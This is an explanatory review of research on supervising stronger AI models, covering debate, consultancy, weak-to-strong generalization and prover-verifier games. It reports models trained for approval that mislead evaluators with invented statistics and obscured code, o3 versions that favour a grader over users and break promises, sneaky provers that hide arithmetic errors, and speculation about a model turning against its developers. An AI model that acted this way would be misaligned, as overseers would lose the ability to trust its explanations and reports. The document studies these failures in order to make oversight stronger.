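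In 52% of the mistakes judges made with human consultants, the most common problem was that they couldn't get the consultant to reveal the key evidence, which an opponent would have quoted. In the debates, the most common problem was that the honest debater failed to use important evidence, which happened in 46% of mistakes. Michael and colleagues expect better debaters to make fewer such errors and better consultants to hide evidence more effectively.

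Khan and colleagues found support for this when they made the speakers more persuasive by choosing each argument from more versions. Judges became more accurate in debate but less accurate in consultancy, because the consultants improved more at arguing for wrong answers than for right ones. Khan and colleagues suggest that the models were already good at defending the truth and had more to learn about deception.

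Roger was more optimistic about the consultancy results. The right answer remained more convincing even after this selection, and Roger expected its advantage to grow if measured in odds. For example, if acceptance rises from 80% to 98% for right answers and from 50% to 90% for wrong ones, the gap falls from 30 points to 8, but the ratio of the odds rises from 4 to about 5.4. A model choosing its side only has to identify the stronger case, so it would still choose the right answer. But this holds only on average, and a model that chooses separately for each question could choose the wrong answer wherever that is more convincing.

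These experiments also make consultancy look worse than it would be in ordinary use. Human consultants convinced judges about 88% of the time when they argued for the right answer and 40% when they argued for the wrong one. If the consultants had argued for the right answer 90% of the time instead of half the time, the same judges would have scored about 85%, slightly more than the 84% they scored in debate. But they would still have accepted 40% of the wrong answers, compared with 16% in debate.

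### What was artificial about hiding the text

The judges in these experiments lacked only the text of the story. With it, they would have had little need for a debate, since Khan and colleagues' AI judge scored 92.5% when it had the text and 76% when it had a debate instead. A judge supervising a superhuman model, however, might have every document and still be unable to follow the reasoning.

Because the judge can't see the text, almost any true quotation also gives the judge new information. Khan and colleagues found that AI judges were most accurate with quotations alone, less accurate with quotations and arguments together, and least accurate with arguments alone. Adding arguments to the quotations therefore helped the speaker defending the wrong answer more than the one defending the right answer.

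The software that marked quotations as genuine was essential. Khan and colleagues note that without it, a dishonest debater could invent a different story in which the wrong answer was right, and the judge could not detect this. Many fields have no equivalent tool.

### A test in which the model chooses

Kenton and colleagues ran the main early test of open consultancy in 2024, using nine tasks with 128 questions each. Three tasks had a hidden text. Five had none and covered mathematics, logic, science and general knowledge, and one combined text with images. Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote the arguments, and the judges were Gemini 1.5 Pro and three weaker models.

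They compared open consultancy with *open debate*, in which one debater argues for the answer it prefers and an opponent must argue for the other. The model preferred the right answer on 88% of the questions with a hidden text, 84% of those without one, and 71% of those with images.

Under open consultancy, the judges were about equally convinced when the model had chosen the wrong answer as when it had chosen the right one. In open debate, they rejected far more of the model's wrong choices but also somewhat more of its right ones.

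Open consultancy gave higher overall accuracy on the questions with a hidden text. On the other questions, the weaker judges also did better with open consultancy, while the strongest judge did about equally well with either method. Because the model was usually right, an opponent had to be very selective to raise accuracy.

Kenton and colleagues' first figures for open consultancy were too low because they had selected transcripts using the judge's preferred answers instead of the consultant's. After the correction, weak judges were roughly as accurate as the consultant answering alone, which they could also have achieved by accepting every answer the consultant chose.

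The judge also found it harder to catch wrong answers the consultant had chosen than wrong answers assigned to it at random. Kenton and colleagues suggest this is because a model chooses wrongly on harder questions, where the judge is likely to struggle too. So assigned consultancy overstates how often a supervisor will face a wrong answer and understates how hard it will be to spot.

Kenton and colleagues approximated the method Roger proposed. They reused transcripts from assigned consultancy, keeping those in which the assigned answer matched the one the model preferred. Nobody had trained the model to choose whichever side would convince the judge, so the test can't show whether that training would lead it to choose the correct answer.

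### Does an opponent beat no help at all?

When Kenton and colleagues assigned the sides, debate gave better results than consultancy on every kind of task. Consultancy is a weak baseline here, as they acknowledge, because the consultant argues for the wrong answer half the time. Comparing debate with the judge answering alone is more informative.

On questions about a text the judge couldn't see, debate helped every judge except the weakest, Gemma 7B. Giving the judge the text helped more, even for weak judges.

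Without a hidden text, the benefit mostly disappeared. GPT-3.5 did somewhat better with a debate than alone. For Gemini 1.0 Pro, the difference was too small to rule out chance. Gemma 7B and Gemini 1.5 Pro did better alone. The debaters were copies of Gemini 1.5 Pro, so they had no extra information to give it.

One reason is that a judge may not recognise a mistake even when a debater points it out. Kenton and colleagues read the transcripts of 12 debates about logic puzzles in which their strongest judge had chosen the wrong answer. In 11 of them, the judge had made a logical error, and often the losing debater had correctly pointed out the flaw in the other side's argument.

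The number of debate rounds made no clear difference, and judges tended to do slightly worse when they could reason before giving a verdict. Neither result fits the hope that judges would get closer to the truth by following an argument further. That hope is based on theorems in complexity theory, which assume that debaters play as well as possible.

### Measuring the reward for honesty

A judge who always accepts the model's answer is right as often as the model, so a judge can be accurate without supervising the model. *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* (Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery, 2025) calls this approach OpenTrust. It would score over 90% on school arithmetic problems if Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose the answers.

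They propose measuring how much more a model gains by arguing for the truth than by arguing for a falsehood. They call this the *agent score difference*:

ASD = log *p*<sub>true</sub> − log *p*<sub>false</sub>

Here *p*<sub>true</sub> is the probability the judge gives to the true answer after hearing a model argue for it. In a separate run, the model argues for the false answer, and *p*<sub>false</sub> is the probability the judge gives to that answer. The two need not add up to 1, because a judge who hears one side at a time may believe both.

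If the judge gives the true answer a probability of 0.8 and the false answer 0.6, the difference is log 0.8 − log 0.6, or about 0.29. Swapping the two probabilities gives −0.29, which means the model does better by lying. OpenTrust scores 0 because the judge believes either answer completely.

The score tests the condition that Roger's argument depends on. A user who accepts whatever a trained model chooses does the same thing as the OpenTrust judge. Only the model's earlier training protects that user, and only if it rewarded the truth more than falsehood.

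Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues tested the measure on 100 arithmetic problems. GPT-4o-mini was the judge, and stronger models, some with a calculator, argued. For this test they used a version of the score equal to 2(*p*<sub>true</sub> − *p*<sub>false</sub>), so its maximum is 2.

| What the judge heard | Agent score difference |
|---|---|
| Debate (four versions) | 1.37 to 1.42 |
| Nothing | 1.24 |
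| One argument, no questions | 1.23 |
| One consultant, with questions (four versions) | 0.28 to 0.37 |

When the judge heard only one argument, models had no more incentive to be truthful than if the judge had ignored them and answered alone. Debate improved the gap between the two probabilities by only 7 to 9 points. GPT-4o-mini could solve much of this arithmetic itself, so there was little room for improvement.

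Consultancy with questions did far worse. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues conclude that talking to the model makes the judge easier to manipulate. But they also gave the consultants different instructions, telling them that their only goal was to convince the judge and that it didn't matter whether the answer or the arguments were correct. This might account for some of the difference.

The measure also depends on models lying as well as they can when an experimenter tells them to, and a model that had learned to deceive might lie better. An average can also hide questions where lying is the better strategy, which a deceptive model would exploit. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues recommend that future work also examine the worst cases.

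### What happens as the gap in ability widens?

In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) studied how supervision changes as the supervised model becomes more capable. They treated supervision as a game between a weaker overseer and a stronger opponent, and rated both with Elo scores, as in chess. A player with a 400-point advantage should win about ten games out of eleven.

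Engels and colleagues ran debates in which two models argued over three rounds and a third judged. They compared each model's skill in these debates with its general ability, which they took from a website where people vote on chatbots' answers. On questions about common misconceptions, more capable models were better judges but no better at misleading a judge. The researchers expected no improvement at misleading, since a stronger dishonest debater faces an equally strong honest one. On one of their other sets of questions, more capable models were not much better in either role.

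This suggests that debate might keep working as models improve, provided the judges improve too. But its prospects are poor when the judge is much weaker than the model. For a 400-point gap in general ability, Engels and colleagues estimated a 51.7% chance of success, even with models of intermediate ability each supervising the next.

At that gap, the judge does barely better than chance. Success rates in the other three games were much lower, between 9.4% and 13.5%, but they aren't directly comparable with debate's, because a judge who picks a side at random wins half of all debates, whereas a random player almost never wins the other games. The debate estimate comes from straight lines fitted to the models' ratings. Engels and colleagues did not test consultancy, so their results don't show whether a single speaker would have done better or worse.

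### Newer tests with people and AI judges

People seem to judge real controversies more accurately when they hear both sides argued. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) recruited people with mainstream or sceptical views about COVID-19 and had them judge factual claims about the disease. Debate raised their accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%. With a consultant, accuracy fell from 61.4% to 60.0%, and people tended to become more confident whether they were right or wrong. The judges had their own opinions and no text was hidden from them, so the gains from debate are harder to attribute to the quotations.

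By contrast, readers in Si and colleagues' study got no better at spotting ChatGPT's mistakes when they saw explanations for both sides. However, those explanations did not respond to each other, as arguments in a debate do.

AI judges gained nothing from either method in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. Their accuracy fell from 84% to 77% with a consultant and from 85% to 79% with a debate, though the second drop could be chance. The two methods affected them in different ways:

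| AI judges' accuracy | Judges who started out right | Judges who started out wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | 92% → 75% | 11% → 21% |
| Debate | 91% → 93% | 13% → 8% |

Judges who heard a consultant moved away from their initial beliefs, while judges who heard a debate came to hold theirs slightly more firmly. The debate judges heard arguments for both sides and seem to have favoured the side they already agreed with. Debate can correct a supervisor's mistakes only if the supervisor is willing to be persuaded by the other side.

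The speakers can also cooperate. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) had two different strong models, such as GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, try to resolve their disagreement in front of a weaker judge. The judge was more accurate than with a debate in 10 of 12 comparisons. This result may depend on the models being honest, since two deceptive models could agree on a wrong answer.

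### A critic who is free to agree

In most debates, one debater has to attack the answer even when it is right. This helps explain why judges rejected right answers more often in open debate in a study by Kenton and colleagues, who suggested letting both debaters choose a side.

Elasky and colleagues ran the most direct comparison with open consultancy so far in May 2026. A stronger model argued for its own code or grid to a weaker judge, either alone or with a critic that could agree or disagree.

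The judges were scored with *macro-F1*, which averages a score for identifying right solutions and a score for identifying wrong ones, so a judge who accepts everything does badly. The critic improved this score in three of five pairings of models and made no difference in the other two. The gain was 14 points when Gemini 3.1 Pro argued and Gemini 3 Flash judged, nearly 16 when Claude Opus 4.6 argued and Opus 4.5 judged, and 7 or 14, depending on the instructions, for a pair of Qwen models judging code.

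Where the critic helped, the judges' false acceptance rate fell by 7 to 10 points, while their false rejection rate stayed about the same. So the judges got better at telling right solutions from wrong ones, rather than just stricter. The critic gave them something to check, such as an input that would make a program fail.

In the three successful pairings, the critic was better than the judge at recognising wrong solutions, and the judge tested what the critic said. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge. The judges also checked much less after hearing the critic, and summarised its disagreement as testimony. With only five pairings, Elasky and colleagues can't tell whether success came from the critic's advantage, the judge's checking or the models' general ability.

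A single critique, written before any rebuttals, gave almost all the benefit with less computation, and further rounds of argument added nothing measurable. A supervisor using a model for code could therefore let it choose its answer and ask a second copy to look for faults. If the copy finds an input that makes the code fail, the supervisor can run the code on that input. For an essay or an experiment plan, there may be no such input to run, and Elasky and colleagues did not test whether a critic would help there.

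## What happens when the model is trained to win the supervisor's approval?

The model gets better at winning approval. It may also get more answers right, but only if it can find right answers and the supervisor approves them more often than wrong ones. If either condition fails, the training mainly rewards persuasion.

### How approval selects explanations

Training makes approved responses more common. Those responses will tend to be right if the model can answer the question. If it can't, all its responses are wrong, and the supervisor approves the ones with the most convincing explanations.

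Suppose a supervisor accepts a wrong explanation 20% of the time. If the model makes 16 independent attempts, the probability that the supervisor accepts at least one is 1 − 0.8<sup>16</sup>, or about 97%. Khan and colleagues selected their debaters' arguments from multiple attempts in this way. Training can go further, because the model learns to write an explanation the supervisor will accept on the first attempt.

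Now suppose the same supervisor accepts explanations for right answers 80% of the time. Without selection, a convincing explanation has a likelihood ratio of 4, meaning the supervisor is four times as likely to accept an explanation for a right answer as one for a wrong answer. If the model makes 16 attempts and presents one the supervisor would accept, the supervisor accepts almost all right answers and 97% of wrong ones, and the ratio falls to about 1.03. For a model that is right 80% of the time, the share of accepted answers that are right drops from 94% to 80%.

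Attempts at the same question are rarely independent, though. A supervisor who knows the answer may reject all 16. In the extreme case, the supervisor accepts any explanation on one question in five and none on the others, so extra attempts don't help the model.

Training for approval can also make a model more accurate. Suppose the supervisor accepts 80% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones, and developers repeatedly train the model to imitate its own approved responses. Each round then multiplies the odds of a right answer by four, so a model that starts at even odds on a question reaches 4 to 1 after one round and 16 to 1 after two. But this doesn't help a model that never finds the right answer. The factor of four also shrinks as the model's explanations for wrong answers become more convincing, and once it reaches 1, approval no longer favours right answers.

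### People's verdicts before and after training

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained small models to win approval and measured the effect on people. In one task, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a program, which counted as correct if it passed every test in a large set.

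Paying people to judge every response during training would have been too expensive, so the reward was computed automatically. For the passages, one reward model was trained on people's verdicts in Khan and colleagues' experiment, and another on data from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare chatbots' responses. For the programs, the model was rewarded for passing the two simplest tests, because people in a pilot study had mostly checked programs with two or three simple tests of their own. This crude reward matched human verdicts almost as well as two people's verdicts matched each other.

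People then judged responses from the models before and after training, without knowing which version had written each one. Thirty-five freelancers had three minutes per question and could consult the passage. Ten students with programming experience had ten minutes per program and could run it. Participants were paid more for correct verdicts.

| Task and source of reward | Change in approval | Wrong verdicts | Wrong answers accepted |
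|---|---|---|---|
| Passages, earlier verdicts on such questions | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Passages, Chatbot Arena votes | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs, two simplest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The models' correctness barely changed in any of the three cases. The last column covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so the rise can't come from the trained model making its mistakes on harder questions. Harder questions were a possible explanation for Zhu and colleagues' finding that raters abandoned correct rejections more often after preference training.

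After training, the share of wrong verdicts on the model's answers about passages rose by 7 to 16 percentage points. Greater leniency alone doesn't explain the rise. About half the answers were right both before and after training, so evaluators who accepted more right and wrong answers alike would have made about as many mistakes as before. The evaluators were also trying at least as hard. They used the full three minutes on the passages, and they spent slightly longer and wrote slightly more tests on the trained model's programs.

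The evaluators' comments suggest that training made the model's arguments for wrong answers more consistent and its invented evidence more believable. Before training, the model sometimes began by defending one answer and ended by defending the other, which let evaluators see that it was wrong. In one case, the trained model made up statistics about the economic benefits of free access to research, and the evaluator cited those statistics as the reason for agreeing.

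The trained model's faulty programs were split into fewer named parts and had more tangled logic. Evaluators who couldn't follow the code relied on their own tests, which these programs often passed. One program passed every test its evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the full test set. The untrained model's program for the same problem passed 58.3%, yet its evaluator easily found the fault because the code was clearly laid out.

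Wen and colleagues also trained models on true correctness, rewarding only right answers and programs that passed all the tests. Correctness rose, while approval rose slightly or fell. False acceptance increased much less than when the reward imitated human judgment. On the passages, this reward did not improve the explanations, and evaluators often found them unconvincing and said they were unsure. The same kind of training with a different reward did not produce the large rise in false acceptance, so that rise came from what the training rewarded.

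### Was the training realistic?

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code and found that the model being trained usually lacked the text needed to answer the question. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, or pieces of words, but the code cut them to fewer than 500. In a comparison of the full and shortened versions, GPT-4o classified 86–88% of the questions as no longer answerable. The reward model received only the question, the two answers and the argument, not the passage.

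Neither the model nor the supervisor could tell which answer was right, so the model had little to learn except how to sound convincing. When Chandna and colleagues repeated the training, the model gave the same letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time.

They then fixed the version that used Chatbot Arena votes. They switched to a newer model that could read longer texts, gave the whole passage to both the model and the reward model, and had the model reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training. In the original experiment, it had fallen from about 52% to about 50%. When they shortened the passages again but kept the newer model, accuracy stayed close to chance.

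The criticism is weaker for the programs. The experiment's code cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited the length of the solutions, which may have encouraged dense programs, but Chandna and colleagues would be surprised if this explained most of the effect. They did not repeat the human evaluations, and they accept that training on feedback can create an incentive to mislead. They say this has already happened in deployed systems that learned from users' reactions.

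Wen and colleagues replied in *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, a version of the critique posted on the forum LessWrong. They said that training software commonly shortens texts, and that they had withheld the passage from the reward model to imitate people who don't have time to check a long document. They stood by their conclusion that the training had produced unintended deception.

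The second part of this reply is reasonable, since a supervisor who can't check the source is the one who needs help. But it doesn't justify hiding most of the passage from the model, which is supposed to know more than its supervisor. The human results still show that models trained this way misled people who had the whole passage, but those results are poor evidence of how often ordinary training produces misleading models.

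Neither experiment gave the passage to the model while withholding it from the reward model, which is the combination that matters most for supervising a stronger model. Both models lacked the information needed to answer in the original experiment, and both had it in the repaired version. A model trained with this advantage could learn to give true answers, if those are easier to argue for, or to argue for whichever answer the reward model tends to score higher.

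### Does the model learn what its judge wants?

A model could become more persuasive just by learning habits that happened to earn approval. It could also learn to infer what its judge rewards and tailor its answers to that. The second possibility is more worrying because the model could then adapt to each new judge.

*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) looked for this behaviour in four versions of OpenAI's reasoning model o3. The versions came from different stages of a single training run that aimed only to improve ability and included no safety training. The research was a collaboration between OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for deception.

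The researchers changed what each version believed about its *grader*, the automated process that scores responses in training. They trained one copy on thousands of invented articles, memos and manuals describing a grader that prefers one style of code and users who prefer another. A second copy learned the reverse. If *f* is one of the two styles, the measure is

grader gap = (rate of *f* when the grader prefers *f* and users don't) − (rate of *f* when users prefer *f* and the grader doesn't)

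A large positive gap means that the model follows the grader over the users. Their preferences have to conflict in this test because a model that has information about only the grader's preference might use it as a guide to what users want.

Across 14 sets of coding tasks, the average gap grew from the early versions to the late ones, whether the grader was in conflict with the users, OpenAI's leadership or an invented European law. When two of those three were in conflict with each other instead, the gaps changed comparatively little, so the later versions had not simply become more obedient to everyone.

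The researchers also tested honesty. The documents now described either a grader that rewarded finishing the task at any cost and leaders who demanded honesty, or the reverse. In the test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool it needed for the task.

| Promises broken | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early version | 40% | 24% |
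| Late version | 87% | 9% |

The late version broke its promise about as often before reading any documents as it did after reading about a grader that rewarded finishing. When it believed that the grader rewarded honesty, it almost stopped breaking its promise. A second test, in which the model was under pressure to falsify a report, gave a similar pattern.

Højmark and colleagues' evidence comes from a single training run and mostly from short coding tasks. It is only indirectly relevant to explanations, because they did not measure how convincing the model's explanations were or whether anyone accepted a wrong answer. But if a model adjusts its code and its honesty to what it believes the grader rewards, it may also adjust its explanations to what it believes a supervisor finds convincing. A supervisor who had measured how reliable the explanations were would then have to measure again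 whenever the model's beliefs about the supervisor changed.

A supervisor can't count on the model to reveal that it is aware of being graded. Højmark and colleagues cite an Anthropic report on Claude Opus 4.8, in which a monitor of the model's internal activity detected awareness of a grader in about 5% of sampled training episodes, including some where neither the instructions nor the model's reasoning mentioned grading.

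### Can a student outdo a flawed teacher?

More hopeful research suggests that a strong model trained on a weak supervisor's verdicts doesn't necessarily copy all the supervisor's mistakes. Collin Burns and colleagues at OpenAI introduced this idea in 2023 as *weak-to-strong generalization*. A large model has already learned a lot from its training text, perhaps including what makes an answer right. If so, the weak supervisor only has to indicate what the model should do, and doesn't have to teach it the subject.

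Their experiments had three steps. They trained a small model on correct labels to act as the teacher. They trained a large model, the student, on labels produced by the teacher. Finally, they trained another copy of the large model on correct labels, to find the best result the student could have achieved, called the ceiling. The measure of success is the share of the gap between teacher and ceiling that the student closes:

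performance gap recovered = (student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher)

If the teacher scores 90.0%, the student 91.5% and the ceiling 93.4%, the student has recovered 1.5 of 3.4 points, or 44%.

Whether a student can outdo its teacher depends on the kind of mistakes the teacher makes. Suppose a teacher labels 1,000 answers and gets 200 labels wrong. If those mistakes are random, no simple rule predicts them, and the student does best by learning to recognise right answers. It may then be right more than 80% of the time. But suppose all 200 mistakes were cases where the teacher accepted a wrong answer that had a confident explanation. The rule "right, or confidently explained" then fits every label, while "right" fits only 800. A capable student can learn the first rule and reproduce the teacher's weakness exactly.

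Training for approval tends to produce systematic mistakes, because it pushes the model towards whatever the supervisor wrongly accepts. The model may also behave well only where the supervisor could have caught it misbehaving. *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* cites a 2025 paper by Wenkai Yang and colleagues, *Super(ficial)-alignment*, in which strong models followed the weak supervision on subjects within the supervisor's knowledge but remained misaligned on subjects outside it.

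The student in the three-step experiment also has no influence over its labels, since the teacher labels a fixed set of examples. If developers later use the student as a reward model, they will train another model to win the student's approval.

In *Combining weak-to-strong generalization with scalable oversight* (2023), Jan Leike, who worked on OpenAI's programme for aligning superhuman AI, acknowledged that OpenAI had not yet studied how well a model trained on a weaker supervisor's verdicts holds up when another model is trained to win its approval. He argued that weak-to-strong generalization and scalable oversight address the same problem in different ways. Scalable oversight improves the supervisor's verdicts, while weak-to-strong generalization improves what a model learns from imperfect ones. Either would be enough if it worked perfectly, but neither does, so developers could combine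 them. For example, they could collect people's verdicts on debates and train their strongest model to extend those verdicts to new debates.

Leike's main reservation was that using weak-to-strong generalization on questions nobody can check is a "leap of faith". The student may have learned to recognise something that only resembled the truth on the questions people could check. A superhuman model would probably also understand when its developers were taking this leap, and that would be a natural time for it to turn against them. Leike therefore preferred other uses of the technique, such as training a model by scalable oversight and then evaluating it with a separate reward model trained from human labels.

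Leike proposed checking a model's claims in many independent ways. Developers could ask the same question in different forms, and compare the answer with the model's own critiques and with what researchers know of its inner workings. Each additional check makes it harder for the model to lie consistently, and with enough checks, doing so might take more ability than the model has.

### Giving the teacher better information

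Lang, Huang and Li (2025), in *Debate Helps Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, tried one of these combinations. Two copies of a 14-billion-parameter model debated whether an answer was correct, over three turns. A 7-billion-parameter model then learned to label answers using the debate, training on questions with known answers so it could learn how much to rely on the arguments. It then labelled new questions, and the larger model trained on those labels.

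In the best version, four weak models each read a different debate about every question, and the student learned from their average label.

| Accuracy | Science questions | Yes-or-no questions | Common-sense reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak teacher, no arguments | 90.0% | 86.0% | 87.5% |
| Student, teacher had no arguments | 91.5% | 88.0% | 88.2% |
| Student, teacher read assigned consultancy | 91.5% | 87.8% | 88.3% |
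| Student, one teacher read a debate | 91.7% | 88.2% | 88.4% |
| Student, four teachers read different debates | 92.6% | 88.7% | 88.8% |
| Ceiling | 93.4% | 89.9% | 89.8% |

The student always did better than the weak teacher did without arguments. With four debates, it recovered 56–76% of the gap on these three tests. A fourth test was about which responses people prefer, but even the ceiling there was only 50.8%, so its results mean little.

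Assigned consultancy gave the student almost no benefit, and a single debate helped only 0.1 to 0.4 points more. Most of the gain appeared when the four teachers read different debates. When four teachers read the same debate, the student did about as well as with one teacher. Different debates may contain different misleading arguments, so averaging the labels could turn some systematic mistakes into random ones.

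These gains are around one percentage point over ordinary labels, and the teacher was already right about nine times in ten. The debaters also weren't trained to persuade this particular teacher. If they had been, their arguments might have made its labels worse instead of better.

### Asking for a critique instead of a verdict

Another way to reduce the effect of the supervisor's mistakes is to ask it for criticism instead of a verdict. In *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners*, the weak model criticises an answer and the strong model then revises it. The critic might point out incomplete reasoning or a condition the answer ignored. It doesn't need to have the right answer, find every error or decide whether to accept the result.

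The tests used graduate-level science questions, instructions that the model had to follow exactly, and competition mathematics.

| Right answers | One attempt | One attempt, critique and revision | Any of 16 attempts | Any of 16 revised attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science | 50.5% | 52.0% | 83.8% | 90.4% |
| Following instructions | 61.6% | 72.1% | 77.8% | 90.8% |
| Mathematics | 71.7% | 75.0% | 86.7% | 90.0% |

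The critic solved only 40% of the mathematics problems itself, yet revising after its critique raised the strong model's score from 43 to 45 out of 60. The last two columns count a question as answered if any of the 16 attempts was right. A user would still have to recognise which attempt was right, which is hard for a weak supervisor.

The critiques may also have helped less than these figures suggest, because the experiment never had the strong model revise its answer without a critique. The researchers did test the worst critiques, choosing where possible one that had led the model to change a right answer to a wrong one. On following instructions, the strong model still reached 88.0% over 16 attempts with these critiques, so much of the gain there probably came from having a second try. The content of the critique clearly mattered on the science questions, where the worst critiques left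 the model at 83.3%, about the same as with no critique, and the best raised it to 92.4%.

The researchers then trained the strong model to work without the critic. At each stage, the strong model wrote eight answers to a question, the weak model criticised them, and the strong model revised them. The researchers kept a critique only if it was relevant and the revised answer was correct. They then trained the strong model to choose the same words without seeing the critique as it had chosen after seeing it. They repeated the process with new answers, because an improved model makes different mistakes.

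Average accuracy at following instructions rose from 61.6% to 68.7%. On 121 science questions kept out of training, accuracy rose from 38.2% to a peak of 42.7%, then fell to 39.3% by the end of training. The gain in science is therefore uncertain, especially as the researchers picked the peak using the same questions they reported it on.

With this method, the weak model doesn't have to judge whether an answer is correct, but training still requires that judgment. The training used an answer key to determine which revised answers were correct, and therefore which critiques to keep, so it did not reward the strong model for convincing the critic that a wrong answer was right. Without an answer key, developers would need a supervisor to approve the revised answers, and the training would again favour whatever that supervisor found convincing.

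## Can a model be trained to give explanations that a weaker supervisor can check?

A model can be trained to give explanations that a weaker supervisor can check, at least for school arithmetic. In 2024, researchers at OpenAI trained a model to write solutions that a much smaller model could check. People with little time then judged these solutions more accurately than those of a model trained only to get the answer right. But the training required a known answer to every problem, and it reduced the model's accuracy. Later work has made this loss of accuracy smaller and extended the method to mathematical proofs, though the proof checkers were at least as strong as the models they checked.

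### A game between a prover and a verifier

*Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games* (Anil, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) introduced a game in which two neural networks train against each other. The verifier, the weaker supervisor, earns reward for answering a yes-or-no question correctly. The prover, the stronger model, earns reward whenever the verifier answers yes, whether or not that is correct.

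In one example, a verifier must decide whether an image contains a blue plus sign. The prover sends a pair of coordinates, and the verifier looks at that spot. If the image contains a plus, the prover does best by pointing to it. If not, the prover points to whatever looks most like one, and a well-trained verifier answers no. The two networks learned this method in training. Verifiers trained with a prover that always helped were easy to deceive because they had never needed to check anything.

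Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, adapted the game to language models and arithmetic word problems. Their prover writes a whole solution and plays two roles, depending on its instructions. Each round has three steps:

1. The small verifier reads solutions, half of them right and half wrong, and learns to give the right ones higher scores.
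2. The prover trains on other problems. In the *helpful* role, it earns the most for right solutions that the verifier scores highly. In the *sneaky* role, it earns the most for wrong solutions that the verifier scores highly.
3. The researchers add the prover's new solutions to the verifier's training examples, and the next round begins.

Both models restart from their original state each round, so only the collection of solutions carries over. If a trick fools the verifier in one round, the verifier is trained on examples of it labelled as wrong in the next, so the prover has to find another.

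### What each side maximises

Let *v*<sub>h</sub> be the verifier's score for the helpful solution, from 0 to 1, and let *c*<sub>h</sub> be 1 if that solution is right and 0 if it is wrong. Let *v*<sub>s</sub> and *c*<sub>s</sub> be the same for the sneaky solution. Averaging over problems (written E), the two utilities are

verifier: −½ E[*l*(*v*<sub>h</sub>, *c*<sub>h</sub>)] − ½ E[*l*(*v*<sub>s</sub>, *c*<sub>s</sub>)]

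prover: ½ E[*r*(*v*<sub>h</sub>, *c*<sub>h</sub>)] + ½ E[*r*(*v*<sub>s</sub>, 1 − *c*<sub>s</sub>)]

The loss *l* is zero when the verifier's score matches the truth and positive otherwise, so the verifier minimizes it by scoring every solution correctly, whether the helpful or the sneaky prover wrote it. The reward *r* depends on that score and on whether the prover wrote the kind of solution it was assigned, which is correct for the helpful prover and incorrect for the sneaky one. A solution of the assigned kind must always get a higher reward than one of the other kind, and among solutions of the assigned kind, a higher score from the verifier must mean a higher reward.

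For example, *r* could be 1 plus the verifier's score if the helpful prover's solution is right or the sneaky prover's is wrong, and 0 otherwise. A right solution from the helpful prover with a score of 0.9 would then earn 1.9, and a wrong one would earn 0 whatever its score. A wrong solution from the sneaky prover with a score of 0.3 would earn 1.3.

### The theorem and its assumptions

Kirchner and colleagues analysed a version of the game in which the verifier first commits to a rule for scoring solutions and the prover then responds as well as it can. The game is at a *verifier-leading Stackelberg equilibrium* when the prover cannot improve its response and the verifier could not do better with another rule, given how the prover would respond to it. They proved that a verifier and a helpful prover are at such an equilibrium exactly when they satisfy completeness and soundness. Completeness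 means that the helpful prover always gives a correct solution and the verifier accepts it. Soundness means that the verifier rejects every wrong solution any prover could write.

If the verifier's rule would accept some wrong solution, the sneaky prover would give that solution and the verifier would score worse. The verifier's best rule, given how the sneaky prover will respond, is therefore one that accepts no wrong solution.

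Anil and colleagues showed that the order of moves matters in their original game. If the prover commits to a strategy first, the verifier can adapt to it, so a prover whose goal is always to get a yes does best by revealing nothing. If the verifier knows the problem and its answer before choosing a rule, it can output the answer without learning to check. If both choose at once, they can get stuck with a verifier that ignores the prover.

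Anil and colleagues' theorem doesn't carry over to real models. It assumes that provers can match any solution to any problem and always give the same solution to the same problem, whereas language models can produce only some of these pairings and choose their words partly at random. Alternating between the two kinds of training isn't guaranteed to reach an equilibrium. The proof also assumes that some verifier can score every solution correctly, which a weak supervisor may be unable to do. *Neural Interactive Proofs* (Hammond and Adam-Day, 2024) shows that the theorem also stops holding once the prover and verifier can use a wider range of strategies than the original proof allowed.

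The theorem therefore shows that the game rewards the right thing. Only experiments can show whether training gets close to it.

### Training on school arithmetic

Kirchner and colleagues used models from the GPT-4 family. The verifier's initial training used about a thousandth as much compute as the prover's. The problems came from a set of school arithmetic questions, plus 100,000 more generated by ChatGPT.

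The helpful prover's solutions became more explicit. In one problem, Aliya is 3, Shawna is three times as old, and Shawna's father is five times as old as Shawna. Before the game, the model wrote, "It follows that Shawna is currently 3<sup>2</sup> = 9 years old." After five rounds, it named each quantity before calculating it and gave the reason for each multiplication.

The sneaky prover's mistakes became harder to spot. An early solution to a problem about selling lemonade rambled about the meaning of the word "lemonade". A later solution, to a problem about two flatmates splitting the cost of paint, was well laid out and sensibly rounded up to whole gallons. But it divided 1,150 square feet by 400 square feet per gallon and got 3.25 instead of 2.875, so it had the flatmates buy four gallons when they needed three.

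To test the verifiers, the researchers trained new sneaky provers against them and counted the training steps each prover needed to find a wrong solution that the verifier accepted. The number generally rose over five rounds. From the second round on, none of the three kinds of sneaky prover succeeded within 8,000 steps against verifiers with a hundredth of the prover's compute. Verifiers with a thousandth of the compute were still vulnerable to two of the three kinds until the last round.

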